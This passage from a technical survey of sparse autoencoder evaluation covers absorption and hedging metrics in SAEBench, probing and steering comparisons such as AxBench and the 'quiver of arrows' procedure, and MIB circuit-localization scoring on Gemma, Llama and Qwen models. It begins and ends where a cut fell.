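The "short" example comes from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, where the main S latent has an F1 of 0.81. The "short" latent overlaps with the S probe about a fifth as much as the main latent does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect was small after the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction, so the model was getting the letter from a latent that most people would label "short".

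### What SAEBench changed

The ablation step works only in early and middle layers. By about layer 18 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, attention heads have copied the first letter from the word's token to the token where the model will answer. Changing the word's activation after that point hardly affects the answer, so the original metric would not detect a latent that had absorbed the letter.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced ablation with a measure of how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, an alternative that the original paper had outlined. For a latent with strength a and direction d, the contribution is a(d · p), where p is now the probe's direction. An input counts as absorbed if:

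- the probe classifies it correctly;
- the main latents together contribute less of the probe's direction than the model's activation contains;
- other latents make positive contributions that fill at least part of the gap.

The score for that input is the other latents' share of the total:

absorption score = C_abs / (C_abs + C_main)

C_main is the sum of the main latents' contributions and C_abs is the sum of the absorbing latents' contributions. Here is an invented example for "short", where the activation's own projection onto the S direction is 7.0.

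| Latent | Strength | Overlap with S probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S (main) | 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| "Short" | 30 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| Size and length | 12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

The main latent contributes 1.2, well below 7.0, and the other two together contribute 4.8, so the score is 4.8 / (4.8 + 1.2) = 0.80. The original metric would not count this input, because the main latent is still weakly active. Karvonen and colleagues changed the metric after they inspected SAEs and found that in some of them, most absorption was partial, shared among several latents, or both.

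SAEBench averages the scores over all the words the probe gets right, counting those that fail the conditions as zero. It reports one minus this average, so higher is better. Each word in the vocabulary counts once, so a feature's failure to fire on a rare word lowers the score as much as a failure on a common one.

The new version works at every layer, but it no longer provides evidence that the model uses what the absorbing latent supplies. The formula has settings for a minimum contribution, a minimum similarity to the probe and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the defaults (0, −1 and the size of the dictionary) exclude almost nothing. Any active latent with even a slight positive overlap counts as absorbing, and latents with negative overlaps can't cancel it out. Small amounts of measured absorption may therefore be accidental overlap.

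### Results by sparsity, width and design

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the linear probes at detecting first letters. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words, and at high L0 they caught more words but made more false detections. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Results differed greatly between letters, and for a rare letter like Z, the sparsest SAEs did best.

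SAEBench confirmed both trends on its own SAEs, although Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse as they got wider. ReLU SAEs scored worst on absorption. Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of absorption. P-Annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training, consistently scored better on absorption than Gated SAEs, even though Gated SAEs reconstruct better.

The 30% to 40% lead that Karvonen and colleagues report for hierarchical designs covers absorption as well as SCR, but they don't explain how they calculated it. The closest published figures are in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). They come from tests of similar SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

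| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

On SAEBench's reversed scale, these absorption rates become 0.95 and 0.51, a lead of 44 percentage points. The stated 30% to 40% is plausible if it means a lead in percentage points over a range of sparsities and competing designs. The table shows a much larger reduction in absorption itself, about 90%. The Matryoshka SAEs also took about 50% longer to train.

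Matryoshka SAEs do well because they train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, and each must reconstruct the activation on its own. In this experiment, the smallest dictionary was the first 2,048 latents, the next was the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the smaller dictionaries have no latent to supply the S direction, and the training loss rises. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also reports less absorption for a different hierarchical design, and a slower increase in absorption with width.

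### Beyond spelling

These measurements all concern first letters, so an SAE with 26 perfect letter latents and no other useful ones would score perfectly. The test also requires a model that represents spelling well, and Pythia-160M may not do so.

Absorption also occurs outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. The example doesn't show how common absorption is for other concepts.

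*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) covers more categories, with 242 for word prefixes, 93 for geography and 499 for organisms. It counts a category as recovered if a single detector, chosen on separate data, reaches an F1 above 0.6. For several first letters, detection was good in narrow dictionaries, worse at intermediate widths and better again in the widest. These curves suggest that general latents don't necessarily keep deteriorating as dictionaries grow, although F1 is not an absorption score.

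Relying on a linear probe seems to be less of a problem, at least for spelling. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures absorption using only labels and latent activations, treating two-letter prefixes such as "st" as the specific concepts within each letter. Across TopK SAEs, its results correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based results.

SAEBench's choice of main latents is a weaker part of the test because it always names at least one per letter, even if no latent represents that letter well. Other latents then supply most of the probe's direction, and the score indicates absorption when the real fault is a missing general latent. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter test but counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4.

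Researchers don't all mean the same thing by absorption, either. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for a parent concept and its children collapsing into one shared direction, as when a single "fruit" latent stands in for apple, banana and pear. They calculate when this is cheaper than separate child latents. If k children are active at once, each differing from the shared direction by an amount α, separate latents cost λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. The shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

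λ > α²k / (k − 1)

In all 30 simulated settings, the switch came within 15% of this threshold. In this case the specific concepts lose their latents, whereas in the pig example the specific latent remains and the general one fails to fire on some inputs where it should. The first-letter test measures only the second problem.

### The cost of lowering absorption

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but worsens hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when an SAE has too few latents for two correlated concepts, the latent for one picks up part of the other. If there is room for "mammal" but not for "pig", mixing some of the pig direction into the mammal latent lowers the average reconstruction error. In a simulation where the child concept (like "pig") was present in a fifth of the parent's (like "mammal") appearances, the latent contained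 about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the mixture adds no active latents.

To detect hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted along the new ones. Hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner dictionaries are in effect narrow SAEs.

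Hedging adds some of the pig direction to the mammal latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. The researchers therefore tried giving the inner dictionaries less weight in training, using a multiplier that is 0 for an ordinary SAE and 1 for a standard Matryoshka SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, a multiplier of about 0.75 beat both on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, and still did well on absorption. SCR scores were better at higher multipliers, which the researchers could not explain. They don't expect any single multiplier to remove both hedging and absorption, since the right balance differs between latents.

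On simulated data, even the best SAE design detects features less accurately than supervised probes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on activations built from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, but their average F1 peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information for more accurate detection.

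## Detecting, steering and deleting named concepts, compared with simple methods

Linear probes detect features better than SAEs in simulated data, and usually in real models too. An SAE learns its latents without labels, which helps when nobody knows what to look for. But a researcher who can name a concept and collect examples of it has simpler options, such as training a probe on the whole activation or asking the model to write about the concept.

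### k-sparse probing

The k-sparse probing that finds the main latents in the absorption test is also SAEBench's test of concept detection. It has four steps.

1. The evaluator runs each text through the model and the SAE, then averages each latent's activation over the text's tokens (mean pooling).
2. For every latent, the evaluator compares the average on texts that have the concept with the average on texts that don't, and ranks the latents by the size of the difference.
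3. The evaluator fits a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to the top k latents only.
4. The classifier's accuracy on new texts is the score.

Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks cover professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of code, and the topics of news articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. They test k = 1, 2 and 5, and use k = 1 for the main results because a concept with its own latent is easiest for a person to work with.

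For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues applied the same procedure to single entries of the activation vector, called residual channels, and got an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Every SAE did clearly better. Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five, using a 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer.

But 0.65 is a low score to beat. Single entries of the vector are often polysemantic, which severely limits a probe that can use only one of them. Probes on the whole activation do far better, reaching 94% accuracy in a side experiment on Pythia-1B by Karvonen and colleagues. They also reached 84% on a copy of the model with random weights. Many of these tasks must be fairly easy if a random network keeps enough information about the words for a probe to reach 84%.

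The SAEs scored within a narrow range, whatever their design, width or sparsity, and the test separates them from raw channels much more easily than from one another. Matryoshka SAEs led at the usual sparsities, but the highest scores at k = 1 came from wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. ReLU was the weakest design on most other tests.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs add anything to the methods a researcher would use anyway. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, a sentence is grammatical, or ChatGPT wrote a text. They ran most of the experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the top 16 or 128 latents at the last token of each text. They compared these probes with five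 methods that used the whole activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe is bound to win on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, the researchers used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and the difference in test AUC measures what SAE probes add to the other methods.

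Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.89. A researcher with access to the SAE would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and get 0.89 on the test data. A researcher without the SAE would use logistic regression and get 0.91, so in this example having the SAE lowers the test score by 0.02.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. This did not surprise Kantamneni and colleagues, because an ordinary probe with enough data can find a good direction without an SAE. They expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents might overfit less.

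| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain from SAEs |
| Unbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain from SAEs |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | Logistic regression often generalised better |

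The procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in these conditions, but they didn't improve the average. Validation data would have been unreliable for choosing between probes under noisy labels and distribution shift, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases.

One dataset shows how an SAE probe can fail under distribution shift. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this limitation.

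Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their probes took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. After Kantamneni's team added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the win rate dropped to 8.7%. Their blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern throughout the project in which SAE results looked promising until the team found a strong baseline.

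SAEs did better at exposing faulty data. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three large language models also differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. Logistic regression could also be used to find mislabelled sentences, so finding them didn't require an SAE, but the latent was considerably more accurate on those sentences than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

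The ninth test in the SAEBench package, sae-probes, is a version of this work. It uses the 113 datasets in place of the original five, and a logistic regression whose penalty on large weights is tuned by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data). Chanin found it the most reliable of the SAEBench tests in the audit. The Gemma Scope SAE mentioned above reached an accuracy of 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five. The test scores only the SAE, so reproducing the original paper's main comparison also requires running the ordinary probes.

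### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in SAEs, reported how well probes could tell whether a user was asking an AI model for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and wanted probes that would still work on unfamiliar kinds of request.

The probes' training data included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to drop its safeguards. It also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as asking how many words the text has. The harder test set came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

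A linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE latent could not fit the training set. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

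Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. The team compared linear probes trained on the reconstructions with probes trained on the original activations. The loss was 0.0018 on familiar test data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A researcher who checked only familiar data would have thought the SAE preserved almost all the relevant information.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed or distorted the concepts that make it up. A sparse probe may also be as likely to pick latents for accidental cues as latents for the real ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The linear probe's score was also already close to the maximum, so SAEs could not have done much better.

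The SAEs did help to clean the data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this experiment and similar results from other groups on probing, unlearning and steering. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour, but argued that if SAEs were a major advance, clear cases where they beat simpler methods should be easier to find.

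### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on detection and steering. Steering here means changing a model's activations as it generates text so that the text includes a given concept. The main dataset has 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept has a latent that supposedly represents it.

The simplest competitor is difference of means. A researcher averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, averages those on texts that don't, and subtracts:

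v = mean(x | concept present) − mean(x | concept absent)

The resulting direction v can be used for both detection and steering. An activation's projection onto v indicates whether the concept is present, and adding a multiple of v to the activations steers the model towards the concept. The method requires no training beyond computing the two averages. On detection, it reached an average AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.695 for SAEs.

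The comparison depends on the SAE's labels as well as its latents. Difference of means learns from examples of the concept, while the SAE is scored on the latent whose label matches the concept. If an automatic label is wrong, the latent fails the test even if it detects some other concept perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

For steering, the model responds to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

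score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a method scores 0 if it just repeats the word "baseball" or if it writes a good poem with no baseball in it.

Prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction telling the subject model to include the concept, averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference of means and 0.165 for SAEs. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, and it gives no information about what happens inside the model. But difference of means, which works on activations as SAEs do, also scored higher than SAEs.

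### Choosing better latents

Several groups have replied that the latents in AxBench were badly chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that a latent can respond to a concept in the input without producing that concept in the output. One of their example latents fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing a phrase. Another promotes "hair" and similar words, and amplifying it by the right amount produces coherent text about someone's hair.

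They measure this with an output score. First they find the 20 tokens that the latent's direction favours most. Then they amplify the latent while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. Computing it takes about one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

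Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test, keeping only latents with a high enough output score. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a single direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
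| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe. Their figure roughly compares the last row with the original result, but their new run scored higher than the original even before filtering. The filter itself raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The last row also averages over only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the rows for the other methods cover all 500, so it doesn't measure performance on the rejected concepts.

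*From Input to Output* (2026) deals with this by measuring steering scores at every level of coverage (the share of concepts a filter keeps). Its filter uses an AI agent that describes both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. On layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the area under the curve with this filter was 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than with no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The average without filtering was 0.140, so scores were very low even with the better filter.

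Other selection methods also help to some extent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports higher AxBench scores on three models after selecting latents by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token, with the smallest relative gain on the largest model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not necessarily the best for steering it. Latents that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour can work about as well, as one would expect if the SAE had split a concept into several parts.

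Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches that passed an output-score filter. They also chose a steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the SAEs then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

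The match with LoRA is less impressive because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, and the new ones, such as "baseball", are probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts. But easier concepts don't explain all of the improvement. On the ratings for including the concept, the gap between SAE steering and prompting nearly disappeared with the new labels but remained clear with the old ones. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, which suggests that most of the improvement came from accurate labels.

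Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some responses that clearly matched the concept, so some AxBench scores may be too low. Even so, they consider prompting hard to match and describe SAE steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They see SAE steering as useful mainly in research, where a successful intervention confirms that a latent's label is right.

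### Unlearning

SAEBench's unlearning test measures a model's accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions after an intervention on the SAE's latents. Accuracy should fall on questions about dangerous biology and stay above 0.99 on unrelated questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Both sets contain only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, so its accuracy starts at 1.0 on both.

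The evaluator tries 16 settings for each SAE, discards those that break the limit, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Suppose one setting lowers biology accuracy to 0.60 and leaves unrelated accuracy at 0.995, while a stronger one lowers biology accuracy to 0.35 and unrelated accuracy to 0.97. The stronger setting deletes more biology knowledge but breaks the limit, so the result is 0.60. This result is somewhat optimistic because the evaluator picks the best setting using the same questions that produce the score.

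The score covers only one subject because only one question set was usable with Gemma-2-2B. It also varies greatly with the layer. On Gemma Scope SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues got the best results at earlier layers and almost no unlearning at the latest layers they tested, whatever the SAE's width. The score also doesn't measure whether SAEs are a good tool for unlearning compared with other methods. The test is based on earlier work by Farrell and colleagues. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, that work found SAEs less effective than baseline methods at removing this kind of knowledge.

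### What a missing baseline hides

A suite that compares SAEs only with other SAEs can show steady progress even when all of them perform worse than a simpler method. In the steering results for layer 31, SAE scores rose from 0.140 to 0.470, but prompting scored 1.072.

SAEBench includes some outside reference points, but they differ from test to test, and some are weak. Its charts show a baseline made from principal components, SCR takes its ceiling from a probe trained on the intended concept, and RAVEL has a supervised reference score of 0.87. Every SAE looks good at detecting concepts when compared with single residual channels, which score 0.65, but most would look bad compared with logistic regression on the whole activation.

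The right baseline also depends on the job. Difference of means needs examples of each concept, and prompting can add a concept to a text but can't reveal which concepts a model has represented. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but it then provides thousands of latents that nobody had to specify. This is its main advantage, and it matters least in tests with labelled concepts. When nobody has specified the concepts in advance, a dictionary that has learned nothing may be a more relevant comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with random baselines of this kind.

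Strong baselines also help show whether differences between SAE designs matter in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probing tests on eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that the SAEBench team trained on Gemma-2-2B. Under standard conditions, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the improvement was much smaller than the variation in scores.

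## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

MIB's circuit localization track covers a model's whole route from input to answer, while probing and steering tests usually examine one activation at a time. An entrant ranks the connections between the model's components by importance. The evaluator then keeps the top-ranked connections, patches all the others, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

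### From a pair of sentences to a score

The best-known task in the track is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the paired counterfactual input, Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is "John". Only the giver's name differs between the two inputs, so any difference between the model's two runs comes from that change.

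The components are the model's attention heads, its MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) and the input embedding. Each component adds its output to the running activation, so a later component's input is the sum of the earlier outputs. An edge is one component's contribution to one later component's input. Patching an edge replaces that contribution with its value from the counterfactual run, without changing what the same source contributes to other components.

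To test a circuit C, the evaluator runs the model on the original sentence with every edge outside C patched. The evaluator then records m, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) Faithfulness compares this difference with those of the full model N and the empty circuit ∅, in which every edge is patched:

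f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 higher than "John". With everything patched, it gives the same output as on the counterfactual sentence and scores "John" 4 higher, so m(∅) = −4. A circuit that scores "Mary" 2 higher then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, and one that scores "Mary" 5.6 higher has a faithfulness of 1.2. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components reduce the right answer's lead, so a circuit that leaves them out can give that answer a larger lead than the full model does.

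The counterfactual partly defines the task. If the counterfactual replaced the giver with a random third name, the circuit would have to account for a different behaviour, the model's preference for "Mary" over that name. Mueller and colleagues therefore fix the pairing for every example. Faithfulness compares only two tokens, so a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the circuit would produce "Mary" rather than some third word.

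The track has 12 combinations of task and model. IOI runs on all four ordinary models, the colour questions on all but GPT-2 Small, and the easier science questions on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Addition, subtraction and the harder science questions run only on Llama. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into separate digits, so they may need several tokens for an arithmetic answer.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

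Keeping the whole model would give perfect faithfulness, so the score has to take size into account. Some methods select edges, others select whole components (nodes), and others select single neurons, which here means entries of a component's output vector. MIB converts all of these to a weighted edge count:

|C| = sum over edges (u, v) in C of |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

N_u is the set of neurons in the sending component u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. If a component has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit uses 16 of its 64 neurons, the component adds 200 × 16/64 = 50 to the count. The circuit's size, k, is the total count divided by the number of edges in the model.

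A method that selects whole nodes is therefore penalised for all of a node's connections, even if it needs only one. But according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), evaluating by whole nodes can make a circuit look better than it is, because the nodes can use connections that the discovery method never identified.

### Two areas from one curve

Researchers used to report the faithfulness of one circuit, which depends on where they set the cut-off for including edges. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two areas:

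CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Here is an invented curve with only four circuit sizes.

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
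| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of its two end values:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.99

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.19

A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The invented method's CPR is close to 1 because its overshoot at larger sizes offsets its shortfall at smaller ones, but both increase its CMD.

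Mueller and colleagues keep both measures because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. Mueller and colleagues therefore build the circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, and the circuits for CMD from the edges with the largest absolute scores.

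Small circuits hardly affect either area, CPR or CMD. Half the width of the curve lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, while the four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer together carry about 1.4% of the weight under the trapezoidal rule. With a random ranking, the recovered performance typically stays near 0 until the circuit contains half the edges, then rises to 1 when it contains them all. That rise alone gives a CPR of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, exactly what random rankings scored on GPT-2 Small, so a CPR of 0.25 is in practice the zero point.

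### How the methods rank edges

The most direct method is exact activation patching. A researcher patches one edge, runs the model, records how much m changes, and repeats this for every edge. The number of runs grows with the number of edges, and each run takes more compute on a larger model. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so exact patching has scores only for GPT-2 Small, Qwen and the small InterpBench model.

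Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the slope of m. In the notation of *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), the estimated effect of the edge from u to v is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v m

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual inputs, and ∇_v m is the slope of m with respect to v's input. This takes only a few runs, but it assumes that the slope stays constant all the way from one value to the other.

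Suppose m rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, so patching in the counterfactual value would lower m by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching would estimate no effect. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between 0 and 3. At 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the slopes are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −0.6, closer to the true −1.

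There are two main ways to choose the intermediate points. The inputs version, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), blends the two sentences' input embeddings, and the model then computes everything else. The activations version blends the activations at each layer separately, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of layers. MIB uses five points, but fewer may be enough. In the 2024 experiments, using only the slopes at the two ends did about as well as integrated gradients on five of six tasks.

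Mask learning uses training to choose which edges to keep. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that determines how likely it is to be kept, or how fully. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the model's output close to the original while penalising the number of edges kept. MIB's example is Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), which evaluates many edges together but needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics card has for the larger models.

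Information flow routes give an edge a high score if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, which suggests that the sender contributed much of that input. The method uses no counterfactuals or interventions. The scores of the edges into each receiver add up to 1, so the evaluators can't compare them across the model. Instead, they start from the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge connected to the circuit so far. For most other methods, they take the n highest-scoring edges.

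### What MIB found

These are the published scores on the public test set for three of the combinations. Each cell gives CMD, then CPR. All the methods used counterfactual values when searching for circuits, except information flow routes and the random rankings.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
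| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.38 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
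| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. Its CMD was at most 0.04 on IOI in all four models and 0.00 on arithmetic, but it rose to 0.22 for Llama on the harder science questions, where plain attribution patching had 0.18. The learned mask matched it on CMD for IOI but had a much lower CPR, as expected, because the mask is trained to reproduce the model's output and is not rewarded for exceeding it.

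Circuits made of whole nodes generally scored poorly, except on CPR for the colour questions. There, integrated gradients applied to nodes had the highest CPR on both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), but its CMDs were 0.29 and 0.33. Plain attribution patching showed the reverse for Qwen on the IOI task, with a decent CMD of 0.15 but a CPR no better than random. This may be because it estimated the size of the effects fairly well but often got their direction wrong, which matters only for CPR.

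Information flow routes beat random rankings on average, but on IOI their CMD was higher (worse) than random on Gemma (0.75 against 0.69) and Llama (0.83 against 0.74). The method scores a connection by the similarity between two vectors, which is weak evidence that the model relies on that connection.

On the private test set, most CMD scores were close to the public ones, but several CPR scores were not. For integrated gradients over inputs, CPR rose from 1.16 to 1.61 for Qwen on the colour questions. It fell from 1.64 to 1.05 for Gemma on the same task and from 0.98 to 0.31 for Llama on the harder science questions. CMD stayed the same in all three cases. CPR also fell a lot for other edge methods on the harder science questions. Either CPR varies a lot between test sets or one of the two published tables contains errors.

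### Why exact patching doesn't always win

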